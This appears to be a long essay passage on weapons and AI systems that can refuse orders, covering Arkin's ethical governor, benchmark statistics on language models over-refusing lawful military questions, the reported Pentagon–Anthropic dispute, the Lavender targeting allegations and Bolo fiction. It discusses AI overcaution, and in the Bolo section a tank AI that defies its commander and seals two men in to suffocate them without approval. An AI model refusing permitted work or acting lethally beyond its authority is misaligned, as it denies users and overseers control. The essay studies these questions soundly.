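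The Army seems to have shown little interest in the result. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in a finished project and get "little or no feedback". His group then turned to other uses. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, extended the argument to robots that care for children and elderly people, and Arkin told the robotics site Robohub that his group had developed an "intervening Ethical Governor" for health care.

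### A veto on lawful orders

Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and Amnesty International has objected to autonomous weapons partly because they can't refuse them. But a weapon that can refuse may also refuse a lawful order, perhaps while the people who gave the order are under attack.

A robot that judges most orders correctly could still be wrong most of the times it refuses one. Suppose commanders give 1,000 orders to fire, of which 10 are unlawful. The robot refuses 9 of the unlawful orders (90 per cent) and mistakenly refuses about 50 of the lawful ones (5 per cent), so about 85 per cent of its refusals are mistakes. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever unlawful orders are rare. A commander who noticed the pattern might start to override every refusal without reading it, including the nine correct ones.

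Tests of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, give some idea of both types of error. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 requests for help breaking the laws of war. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests. This is encouraging, but a model that refused every military question, including lawful ones, would have scored 100 per cent.

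*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested for the opposite error, refusing legitimate requests, with 221 questions written by American army veterans. Of 31 public models, one refused 98.2 per cent of the questions, and none answered more than about two-thirds. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer refusals among 21 models given 519 multiple-choice questions on American military rules. Most refused none, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7 per cent.

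The questions probably explain most of this difference. The veterans deliberately wrote questions that a model was likely to refuse, while Johns and colleagues removed violent wording. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" still seemed to trigger some of the remaining refusals. Johns and colleagues argue that even rare refusals matter because they tend to concern serious decisions, such as when a soldier may open fire.

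*WARBENCH* (2026) found that how often a model refused military requests was a poor predictor of how well it obeyed the laws of war when it did answer. Mistaken refusals would be easier to accept if the models that refused most also followed the law best. All these tests used written questions, and none of the models controlled a weapon.

FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for a company that develops military AI, want a military model to make "zero refusals". This is a reasonable aim for a reference tool, since a soldier may need to know how a bomb works in order to avoid it, and a person still decides what to do with the answer. It is harder to defend for a machine that fires the weapon itself, because a refusal may be the last chance to stop an unlawful attack.

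Governments also worry about unpredictable refusals. In February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use, an American official reportedly raised the risk that the company's model, Claude, might unexpectedly block an operation (Kurdistan24, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Ties with Anthropic Over AI Autonomous Weapons Dispute*). By August, a federal judge had sided with Anthropic and called the government's treatment of it retaliation, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). The ruling concerned the company's right to disagree with the government and did not settle when a machine should refuse an order.

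### Narrower vetoes and harder overrides

One way to reduce mistaken refusals is to give the machine less to judge. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) criticised Arkin's governor as an attempt to reason about everything that is ethically permissible. They proposed a weapon that would disobey only if it unexpectedly detected a protected symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender. For example, a missile heading for a warehouse would turn away if it detected a red cross on the roof.

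An enemy could paint a false red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be a war crime, that checking with the Red Cross could expose it, and that the weapon would respond only to a symbol its commanders didn't already know about. Once the commanders had investigated the false cross, they could order another attack. More subtly, an enemy could alter a sign so that a machine misreads it but a person notices nothing odd. Researchers have done this to stop signs, although another team found that a different type of vision software read the same signs correctly every time.

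Such a weapon might have spared the medical tent in "Malak", because the tent had an emblem on its roof, but it would not have stopped an attack on an unmarked house with as many children inside. A narrow veto produces fewer mistaken refusals partly because it leaves out most of the reasons for refusing.

Another approach is to let the robot question an order but not block it. Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether the law already requires something like this. Commanders must take all feasible precautions before an attack, and using an AI system that could catch their mistakes might count as a precaution. At the depot, the robot would tell the sergeant that it thinks the object is a pipe and ask her to look again. If the man turned out to have a rifle, she would have lost a few seconds. But a commander who has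 already made up his mind, as Azrael's apparently has, can dismiss the robot's question as easily as he could override its veto.

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose that whether a user can overrule a machine should depend on why it refused. If it refused because an order was illegal or unethical, the user could overrule it after accepting liability. The user could not do this if the order endangered other people, because those people haven't agreed to the risk. The paper discusses robots in general and does not mention weapons.

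This scheme is hard to apply to an armed robot, because every order to shoot endangers another person. If the sergeant can never override a refusal on those grounds, she can't make the robot fire at a saboteur it has mistaken for a plumber. If she can override it by accepting liability, she can also make the robot shoot a real plumber, and her accepting the blame doesn't make him any safer.

Arkin's two-key rule is a compromise between these positions because it allows the shot but makes it hard to order. The rule is less useful the more often the robot refuses by mistake. If the sergeant and her captain have to overrule the robot several times a night, the captain may start to approve her requests automatically, and the second key will then add little except delay.

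Thumfart (2023), in *The democratic offset*, supports built-in limits on illegal orders but thinks designs like Arkin's focus too much on technology. People also need a society where they can learn to disobey and are free to do so. Human soldiers can refuse to fight in a war they consider illegitimate, but autonomous weapons would not. Arkin's governor checks each attack separately, so a government could still use it in an army of drones that invades a neighbour while sparing cemeteries and hospitals.

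## Approval that comes too fast, too late or not at all

An authorisation lock can fail because the captain turns the second key automatically, without taking the time to check the shot. It can also fail because the answer arrives after the enemy's missile, or because nobody is there to answer.

### A soldier whose guns fire before she decides

Peter Watts's story "Collateral" (2014), available online at Lightspeed, is an extreme case of approval that comes too fast. Nandita Becker, a Canadian army corporal, carries guns on her shoulders and has implants that read her brain and fire the guns. One night on a Pacific island, she kills six people in fishing boats. They were unarmed students recording a re-enactment of their ancestors' daily lives.

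The implants detect Becker's intention to shoot as it forms, before she is aware of it. She compares it to a bubble rising from the bottom of a lake, which she can't see until it breaks the surface. An expert explains on television that the implants also adjust the intention. They factor in radio traffic, satellite data and anything else she hasn't had time to absorb, then do what they predict she would do if she knew it all.

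Watts doesn't say how far ahead of her the implants act. The only figure in the story is 600 milliseconds, which is how much faster she completes a simulated exercise after surgery removes her remorse. Real experiments give a rough idea of the scale. Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported in 1983 that a slow build-up of brain activity started about 550 milliseconds before people moved a hand, but that people became aware of wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before. Implants that fired at the start of the build-up would act about a third of a second before she was aware of wanting to move.

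People can still change their minds in that time. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) used a computer to detect the build-up and show a stop signal when it predicted a movement. Participants could often cancel the movement until about 200 milliseconds before it began. Aaron Schurger and colleagues argued in 2012 that the early activity may be largely random fluctuation rather than a decision. If they are right, Becker's implants would sometimes kill somebody because of an impulse she would have dropped.

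Becker has a good answer to this, which is that by her own count she would have died at least four times if she had always waited until she knew what she was shooting at. She also at least begins the decision herself, unlike Murphy in *RoboCop*, whose software decides and then makes him feel that he did. But she loses the moment when she could have looked at the people in the boats and changed her mind.

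Speed may be only part of the explanation. Becker doesn't remember seeing or hearing the boats approach, only that they were suddenly there. A journalist, Amal Sabrie, later gives her a radio signal that one of the students recorded that night. When Becker plays it back, she blacks out for between 20 and 63 seconds, although her combat system supposedly has no radio receiver. She suspects her own side. Watts leaves open whether she is right, but if somebody switched her off while the boats came close, they staged the surprise that her implants reacted to.

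The army blames a malfunction. A commentator in the story asks what will become of war crimes if "every massacre can be defined as an industrial accident". In the end Becker murders Sabrie and 73 other people in a nightclub with her bare hands, so that nobody can blame the machines. In *Out of the Loop*, a study of drone fiction, Schotland reads Sabrie's murder as an attempt to discredit the military programme that made Becker.

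### Twenty seconds for each name

Commanders can also leave ordinary analysts, who have no implants, very little time to think. The best-known allegation concerns Lavender, a computer system the Israeli military has used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported the allegation in April 2024 in *‘Lavender’*, a +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

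According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists, and didn't require them to check why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. According to Fortune (2024), the army had in earlier years allowed assassinations only of senior Hamas operatives it had assessed thoroughly.

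The system's reported error rate was about 10 per cent. It could, for example, mistake a man for a Hamas member because he shared a member's name or had inherited a member's old phone number (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Checking that the target is a man would not catch either mistake.

Israel disputes this account. It says the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Its rules, as The Conversation (2024) quotes them, require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

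Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts partly agree. It compares the system to a specialised search engine and points out that gathering data is different from analysing it, so the main issue is what people do after the system produces its initial results. Analysts in a hurry can skip an independent examination even when a rule requires it, so the rule doesn't refute the officers. Six officers also can't establish what everyone else did. The system's records of how long each analyst took and how many names each rejected would settle much of the dispute.

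An Israeli intelligence officer had earlier told Middle East Eye, a news site, that human review of every target the AI generated was "not feasible at all". That is less obvious once the hours are counted. Reviewing 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At 20 minutes each, it would take about 12,300 hours, or a month's work for 77 people. Finding 77 qualified analysts might have been hard, since they are scarce in a war and targets move. But a large army could probably have made longer checks if it had accepted fewer or later attacks.

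### What a hurried check catches

Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 attacks and 100 of them are mistakes, which matches the error rate reported for Lavender. An analyst has 20 seconds to review each one. She catches 10 of the mistakes (an invented figure) and approves everything else.

Her 20-second checks are worthwhile because they have spared 10 people. But 990 attacks go ahead, 90 of them against the wrong person, so the error rate has fallen only from 10 per cent to about 9.1 per cent. Those 90 attacks now have a human's approval. Someone who reads the log later will see that she agreed with the machine 99 per cent of the time and could conclude that the machine is excellent.

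Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how easily a machine can sway a person's decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, more than 500 people played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked with a symbol for friend or enemy. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it was a friend or an enemy. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

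Although the robot's opinions were random, people changed their answer in more than half of the cases where it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The participants were students and online volunteers, and the task was deliberately hard, so trained soldiers with a clearer picture might resist the robot's influence better. But the analyst shares one important disadvantage with the participants, since she too has only a glimpse of the evidence and an adviser that sounds sure.

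How much people rely on an AI's advice seems to depend on their experience with AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew most. The study didn't follow anyone through training, so it can't show what a course would do. But it gives an army some reason to worry that a single afternoon's introduction to the system would make its analysts trust it more without making them more careful.

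An army could also measure how often its analysts approve wrong targets as they work. Airport security software sometimes inserts a false image of a weapon into an X-ray to see whether the screener notices. Lavender's managers could have added names they knew were wrong to each day's list, blocked any attack on those people, and counted how many of the names the analysts rejected.

A low rejection rate also affects how much of the outcome the analyst can be said to have caused. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, put a number on this with information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. In simplified form, the human's share is

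R = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Z is the outcome, in this case whether the army attacks a given person, and Y is the machine's recommendation. H(Z) measures how uncertain an observer is about the outcome before seeing the recommendation, and H(Z | Y) measures how uncertain they are afterwards. R is 0 if the recommendation fully determines the outcome, and 1 if it doesn't help an observer predict what the human will do.

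Suppose the machine assesses 2,000 people and recommends attacking 1,000 of them. The analyst approves 990 of those attacks and never attacks anyone the machine has cleared. The uncertainty about whether a given person is attacked, H(Z), is then almost exactly 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Once the machine's recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty, H(Z | Y), is about 0.04 bits. The analyst's share is the second figure divided by the first, or about 4 per cent, although nobody is attacked without her consent.

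Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's share is often low even when she has a major role. They therefore call it misleading to promise a human in the loop or *meaningful human control*, the demand that people keep enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. Their model leaves out time and assumes that conditions stay the same. It also measures a person's influence, not how careful she is, so the analyst could raise her score by rejecting names at random, and a conscientious analyst working with an excellent machine would score as low as a lazy one.

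The low score still shows why blaming her for the 90 mistakes seems unfair. Douer and Meyer use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure, the way the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

### Seconds to save a ship

An office can fix a hurried check by allowing more time. A ship with a missile coming at it can't. The time left for a human answer, *t*, is roughly

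t = (R − r)/v − m,

where R is the distance at which the ship detects the missile, r is the distance by which it must destroy it, v is the missile's speed, and m is the time the ship's own equipment needs.

A ship might detect a missile 15 kilometres away and have to destroy it before it comes within 3 kilometres. The ship's equipment needs 10 seconds, five to confirm the detection and five for the defensive missile to fly out. These are round numbers for illustration, not the performance of any real system.

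| Missile's speed | Time to cover the 12 km | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres a second (just below the speed of sound) | 40 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 900 metres a second | 13.3 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

An officer who took 20 seconds over each decision could deal with one slow missile. Four slow missiles arriving together would leave her seven and a half seconds for each. A fast missile would hit the ship about 17 seconds after detection, before she had decided.

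Real warships have fired on incoming missiles late or not at all. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The frigate had a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot down a missile by itself, but the crew had left it on standby. In January 2024, according to CNN, the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx against a cruise missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers a mile in just over five seconds.

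Navies let such a gun fire without approval for each shot partly because time is short, but also because its usual target is a missile with nobody on board, civilians are rarely close by at sea, and a person decides when to switch the gun on. American policy, as Douer and Meyer described it, therefore allowed weapons to choose and attack targets under human supervision for local defence, such as protecting ships and bases.

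The crew are then on the loop, able to stop a shot, but Schotland observes that supervisors in this position often have little time to step in. With only three seconds, that power makes little difference. The most important human judgement comes earlier, when an officer looks at what else is in the area and turns the gun on.

A little more time may not help if the person has nothing to check the machine against. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery's computer misidentified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing the jet's two airmen. They acted quickly enough to have saved themselves from a real missile, but most of what they knew about the aircraft came from the computer.

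The ship's exception doesn't easily apply to the fuel depot. A man running at five metres a second takes 20 seconds to cross a 100-metre yard, which gives the sergeant time to look at the man's pipe. Unlike the missile, he is also a person. The case for letting the robot fire without asking would be much stronger if it were shooting down a rocket aimed at the depot.

### A tank whose commander doesn't answer

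The American science fiction writer Keith Laumer introduced the Bolos in 1960. They are enormous tanks, and the later models are self-aware and fiercely loyal to humanity. Other writers continued the series. In David Weber's "Miles to Go" (1995), published in a *Bolos* volume by Weber and Evans, such a tank needs permission and nobody is there to give it.

The Bolos' makers have always worried about losing control of them. In an early chapter that the publisher, Baen, has put online, tank commander Paul Merrit explains that Bolos long had full use of their minds only in battle. His tank, Nike, is an experimental model with fewer restrictions. She has spent decades forgotten on a farming planet, recites poetry and is plainly attached to him.

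Nike is on an exercise when two large transport ships approach. They are navy models but don't transmit the navy's identifying signal. She puts the chance that they are attacking at 92.36 per cent, aims her guns at both and calls Merrit for authorisation. He doesn't reply because Colonel Sanders, a traitor in his brigade, has shot him, and Merrit is trying to escape in a damaged aircraft.

Without Merrit, Nike may fire only if the ships do something obviously hostile. Soon an explosion destroys a building at the old naval base. Her estimate rises to 98.965 per cent, high enough for her to fire without him. By then the leading ship has passed below her horizon. She destroys the other after it has dropped two pods carrying heavy tanks. The leading ship lands its troops near the capital, and a local farmer then shoots it down with the base's forgotten missiles.

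The delay leads to deaths, but the rule behind it is reasonable. At 92 per cent there is about one chance in 13 that the ships are friendly, and each has room for three battalions of infantry. Nike's lock is also more sensible than the depot sentry's, because silence makes her wait for stronger evidence instead of disarming her for good. An attacker who knew the rule could still exploit it by cutting her off from Merrit and delaying any openly hostile act for as long as possible.

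A second safeguard, a program nicknamed the Omega Worm, does more harm. Every self-aware Bolo contains the program, which erases its mind if it disobeys a direct order from its properly identified commander. In another chapter from Baen, Merrit tells Nike that no undamaged Bolo in good repair has ever violated an order, and Nike privately can't imagine one that would.

Merrit reaches Nike and dies inside her. Back at the base, Sanders searches his files and finds the new command code. The code and his rank together make him her lawful commander, although she knows he is a traitor and a murderer. He orders her to return to base and rescue him. She acknowledges the order and rejects it, and the worm starts to delete her.

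Nike slows the worm by copying her files almost as fast as it destroys them. She calculates that she can fight for about 49 more minutes, which is too little time for careful tactics, so she charges the enemy head-on. She expects their guns to destroy her before the worm finishes, but also expects to do enough damage for the local militia to win. A program built to stop a rogue tank has ruined the planet's only heavy defence because she disobeyed a man readers would not want her to obey.

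The worm has the same flaw as the code locks on nuclear weapons, which accept anyone who has the code, and it also destroys the machine that notices the flaw. A milder penalty would have done less damage. The worm could have required a second officer to confirm the order, or locked Nike's guns for an hour while somebody investigated, although an hour without guns would also have lost this battle. Later in the series' history, the Brigade changes the conditions that trigger the worm.

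Nike is a less harmless victim than this account suggests. Before Sanders finds the code, she traps him and another man in his bunker by welding the hatches shut and having maintenance robots seal the air vents. She admits that she does this out of hatred, and she ignores Sanders when he begs her to stop. Both men are traitors and one could call it an act of war, but no human approved it, and no rule about weapons covered welding equipment. Her actions would give some support to a designer who feared what a grieving Bolo might do.

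In another of Weber's stories from Baen, a Bolo called Shiva receives an order to kill every member of an alien species on a planet, and "respectfully" declines. A program that punishes all disobedience alike would punish this refusal as if it were a mutiny. The commanders in "Malak" can overrule their drone, but they also have no way to tell whether its objections are sound.

### When the link drops in Ukraine

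In Ukraine, silence from the operator usually means that the enemy has jammed the radio. A small attack drone needs a steady signal to send pictures to its operator and receive commands, and it often loses that signal close to the target, where jammers are strongest and the drone is flying low. A defender would need only a jammer to defeat a drone that had to stop whenever it lost the signal.

Both sides have therefore worked on drones that can finish an attack alone. Typically, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if the link drops. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20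 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. An improvement that large is a strong reason for an army to give up control over the last part of the flight.

The change also affected long-range raids. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries. Its security service, the SBU, said that some of the drones lost their signal and switched to artificial intelligence, then followed a planned route and set off their warheads when they reached the designated target.

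A person has already selected the target for these drones, whereas Nike selects her own when she fires without Merrit. Under the Pentagon's rule on lost communications, a semi-autonomous weapon may likewise continue against a target that an operator chose, but may not pick a new one. The pilot does lose the chance to call the attack off. If a drone flying at 20 metres a second locks on to a lorry from a kilometre away, it takes 50 seconds to arrive. A family could walk up to the lorry in that time, and the pilot would be unable to stop the drone.

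Jamming doesn't make autonomy inevitable. Both armies have also used drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which carries pictures and commands and can't be jammed. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. But the pilot sees the target until the last moment and can still turn the drone away, which suggests that some of the pressure for autonomy comes from cost and convenience.

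*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) accepts that delays and unstable links are normal in war. It proposes that a commander tell the machine the mission's purpose, the acceptable risk and the limits, and let it make local decisions within them. Officers already do much the same with soldiers they can't supervise. The paper argues that the demand for meaningful human control assumes a simpler machine and a commander who manages every detail.

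Officers give soldiers this freedom because they trust them to recognise when the instructions no longer fit. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several of the principles involved. At the depot, the sergeant could tell the robot at dusk what to do if the telephone line went dead. If she told it to shoot anyone carrying a long object, she would have decided about the plumber before he climbed the fence and without seeing that he was carrying a pipe.

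## The argument that software cannot make a moral judgement

A more careful instruction might save the plumber, but many of these stories imply that no rule would be good enough. Ned, the police robot in "Arm of the Law", claims to make no moral decision when it obeys an order, and the Dreyfus Act in *RoboCop* reserves the trigger for beings who understand what death means. The argument behind such stories runs roughly like this:

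1. Killing someone rightly requires moral judgement.
2. No set of rules can replace moral judgement.
3. Software only follows rules.
4. Therefore software can't kill rightly, so a person must decide.

The last step doesn't fully follow. Even if software can't judge, handing the decision to a person helps only if the person does judge, and an analyst who approves a bombing after 20 seconds may barely be judging. One could also conclude that nobody should shoot. But if the three premises are true, they are a good reason to stop a robot from firing by itself.

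### Experts who no longer use rules

The best-known case for the second premise comes from Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher whose name the film gives its senator. From the 1960s he argued against researchers who hoped to create artificial intelligence by writing down what experts know. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people learn a skill such as driving. A beginner follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With practice she notices things the rules leave out, like the sound of the engine on a hill, and eventually she changes gear without thinking. If an engineer asks for her rules, she can give only the ones she learned as a beginner, and a program built from them will drive like a beginner.

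The brothers also tried a small experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, added up numbers at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own. This was only one player, but he can hardly have been reasoning his way through rules while doing sums. (His brain may have followed rules he wasn't aware of, which the experiment can't rule out.)

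Dreyfus also objected that rules need interpreting. If the depot robot may fire only at armed men, it needs a further rule for what counts as armed, and another for telling a rifle from a pipe in bad light. At some point a person just sees that the object is a pipe. Dreyfus thought a program made of rules could never do this.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. It didn't play the way Kaplan did, so Dreyfus could be wrong about what machines can do even if he was right about how experts think. But everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, and no comparable test can show whether somebody was right to shoot the man on the fence.

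In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser based an objection to autonomous weapons partly on Dreyfus's work. They called it the *anti-codifiability* objection, because it holds that nobody can write moral judgement down as a code. John Danaher explains in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) that they wanted an objection that engineers couldn't remove with better sensors.

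John McDowell wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, there would be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that general principles play no part in moral judgement, because the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. If a man is running away from a fuel depot, that is usually a reason to hold fire, but it may be a reason to shoot if he has just left a bomb under the tanks and is holding the detonator.

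Danaher finds the view fairly plausible but isn't certain of it. He also doubts that anyone could prove it well enough to persuade everyone to give up the weapons. That doubt seems right, since philosophers have long disagreed about moral rules, and an army is unlikely to hold off on using the weapons until they agree.

### Rules for a small enough job

An army doesn't need a robot with a complete moral outlook. The depot sentry only has to decide whether to shoot people who climb a fence, and lawyers have already written many rules about that. Duncan MacIntosh's *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016) even argues that the values behind the rule of law are a reason to automate it. The idea has some appeal, because software that applied the same rule to every intruder would not be swayed by grudges or tiredness.

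The laws of war are not very precise, though. They forbid an attack if the expected civilian losses would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage, but they don't give a number. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor needed a number, so people had to supply it. Schotland quotes another hard case from the lawyer Charles Trumbull, a pick-up truck that is almost certainly civilian outside a supermarket but may be a lawful target near a terrorist camp. A programmer could write a rule for trucks near camps, then an exception for the baker who delivers bread there, then an exception for bakers who also deliver ammunition. McDowell predicts that such exceptions never end.

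A robot with a narrow enough job may need only a short list of rules. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) argues that the ethical case for letting machines choose targets, at least in specific settings, is stronger than critics usually admit, although he still thinks something is wrong with it. Suppose a navy sends a robot to hunt submarines in a stretch of deep ocean where only enemy warships dive. The robot would meet very few civilians. A short list of rules might be enough there, because the officers who chose the area have already dealt with most of the hard questions. They would have to reconsider if a research vessel started sending scientists down.

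A limited role therefore partly answers the second premise. Rules can be enough where people have made difficult cases rare, but someone still has to judge whether those cases remain rare. The depot is less suitable than the deep ocean because civilians such as plumbers sometimes climb fences.

### Two meanings of "rule"

The third premise fits a program like Arkin's governor, whose designers wrote out each prohibition. It fits machine learning less well. Engineers can teach a neural network to tell rifles from pipes without writing a rule for what a rifle looks like. They show it thousands of labelled pictures and adjust millions of numbers inside it until its answers match the labels. Danaher suggests that machines could learn moral distinctions from sample cases in much the same way, or that engineers might one day copy a human brain in software. Dreyfus later took an interest in neural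 networks, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do.

A defender of the premise can reply that the network still follows rules, since its processor multiplies and adds exactly as instructed. It does, but these are rules of arithmetic, and McDowell was writing about moral principles that a person could state. Kaplan's brain cells presumably obey the laws of physics, but that doesn't mean he couldn't play chess.

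The argument works only if "rules" means the same thing in the second and third premises. If it means written moral principles, the third premise is false of systems that learn from examples. If it means instructions of any kind, including arithmetic, the second premise is a much stronger claim, which neither McDowell's examples nor Dreyfus's drivers establish.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) does prove a limit on programs of every kind. It constructs a situation in which one of two choices is clearly better but a robot can't work out which. The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a bomb will go off only if a certain program ever stops, and the robot can disarm it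 only by sacrificing one person. The robot should disarm the bomb if the program will stop and leave it alone otherwise. Whatever software the robot runs, a villain who knew that software could write a program that the robot would misjudge or never finish analysing.

The proof is sound, and Englert and colleagues admit that the situation is artificial. But the proof does little to justify the sergeant's role. She has no general method for predicting whether programs will stop either, and a second robot with different software might get the villain's case right. The first robot lacks a fact about the bomb, which isn't the same as lacking a conscience.

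A more ordinary weakness of learning from examples is that the machine also learns any errors in the labels. If an army's records list every dead man of fighting age as a militant, a network trained on them will tend to classify men of that age as militants. Arkin's team could find and delete a bad rule, but in a trained network the same mistake may be spread over millions of numbers, and engineers may not discover it until somebody dies.

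### Good behaviour and good reasons

Even if engineers overcame all this, and the robot's answers matched those the sergeant would give at her best, it would be debatable whether the robot had made a moral judgement or only produced the same output as someone who had. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good would have to make moral judgements of its own, and that people have barely started on the questions this raises. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack many of the mental capacities people need for moral decisions, such as empathy.

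Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second objection is that a machine can't act for the right reasons. A soldier might enlist because he hates the enemy's race, yet only ever shoot people he may lawfully shoot. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him. The philosophers think we should be similarly uneasy about sending a robot, because the value of a human life is never one of its reasons for acting.

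Bad reasons are partly a practical worry, because someone who acts well for a bad reason may not do so when the situation changes. The racist soldier may behave lawfully only while his officers are watching, and Azrael, the drone in "Malak", passed its technicians' tests although it had learned to avoid screams for the wrong reason. If the sergeant spares the man because he is a person, she will probably also spare the next man, who is carrying a fishing rod. A robot that spared the first man because its score for "rifle" came out at 0.4 might not spare the second. More testing could reduce this worry, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the reasons themselves.

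Oddly, that purer objection counts against a landmine that spares children but not against an ordinary one, which kills whoever steps on it. The smarter mine might recognise children and spare them, but it would then be choosing whom to kill, and not for the right reasons. Purves and his co-authors accept this and say that the benefit to civilians could outweigh the objection, though a family living beside the minefield would probably not see the mine's choosing as a drawback.

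### Twenty per cent or five

The first premise is that killing rightly requires judgement, and Danaher challenges it with an example. A human soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and often mistaken about the facts, so he picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. A robot has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would make 200 wrongful ones and the robot 50. One would need a very good reason to prefer the soldier, and the fact that he understands what he is doing doesn't seem enough to justify 150 more wrongful attacks.

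Purves and his co-authors concede some of this. They distinguish mistakes about facts, mistakes in carrying out a decision and moral mistakes, and they expect robots to do better on the first two. Arkin's defence of robots also depends on comparing them with real soldiers. His main point, as Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* puts it, is that a robot only has to be morally better than the average human soldier, not perfect. That average is not always high. When US Army medical researchers surveyed American troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property when it wasn't necessary.

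Error rates would be hard to establish before a war, however. A robot might have a 5 per cent error rate on a test range and a far higher one once enemy soldiers start disguising themselves as plumbers. If a thousand depots use the same software, their robots may also all shoot plumbers by mistake on the same night, whereas a thousand sergeants would make different mistakes.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) defends developing such weapons partly with Strawser's principle that a commander shouldn't expose a soldier to lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal. This is a good reason to send a robot into the yard instead of the sergeant, but a much weaker reason to let it fire without her permission, because she can give that from a hut on the far side of the site.

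Danaher's choice between a soldier and a robot also leaves out the arrangement in these stories, where the robot finds the target and a person approves it. If the sergeant caught a fifth of the robot's 50 mistakes, 40 wrongful attacks would remain, though she might also block some justified ones. An authorisation lock can combine the machine's accuracy with some human judgement, as long as her approval doesn't make the robot's designers careless.

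### A boy in a market

Ken Liu's short story "In the Loop" raises most of these questions through a single death. It came out in English in July 2014, but *Short Fiction*, the bibliography on Liu's website, lists a Chinese translation from November 2013 under a title that means roughly "Enemy-Killing Algorithm".

In Schotland's account, Kyra's father was a drone operator who knew that he was responsible for exactly 3,251 deaths. He became abusive at home and later killed himself. As an adult, Kyra takes a job with a company building a drone that will decide by itself whether to fire, so that nobody else will have to live with that responsibility. Her boss tells her that people make this decision badly when the intelligence is confusing, because they either hesitate too long or fire too soon.

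Her task is to program an ethical governor for a drone that will fly over crowded cities. She has to give a number to every life that an attack might endanger. Americans get the highest values, then allies, and the poor and desperate get less. When she hesitates, her boss tells her that the point of war is to prefer the lives of one group to those of another. He speaks approvingly of a real American project from the Second World War, in which the army used Japanese American soldiers as bait to train dogs to attack Japanese troops. (The dogs didn't learn it, and the army gave up.)

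Then the enemy starts recruiting children, and Kyra follows instructions to weaken the rule that protects children. In a busy market, a boy with a mental disability runs towards an American, probably out of curiosity. The drone kills the boy with a single shot. The Senate investigates, and Kyra's boss tells her she did nothing wrong and mistakes happen.

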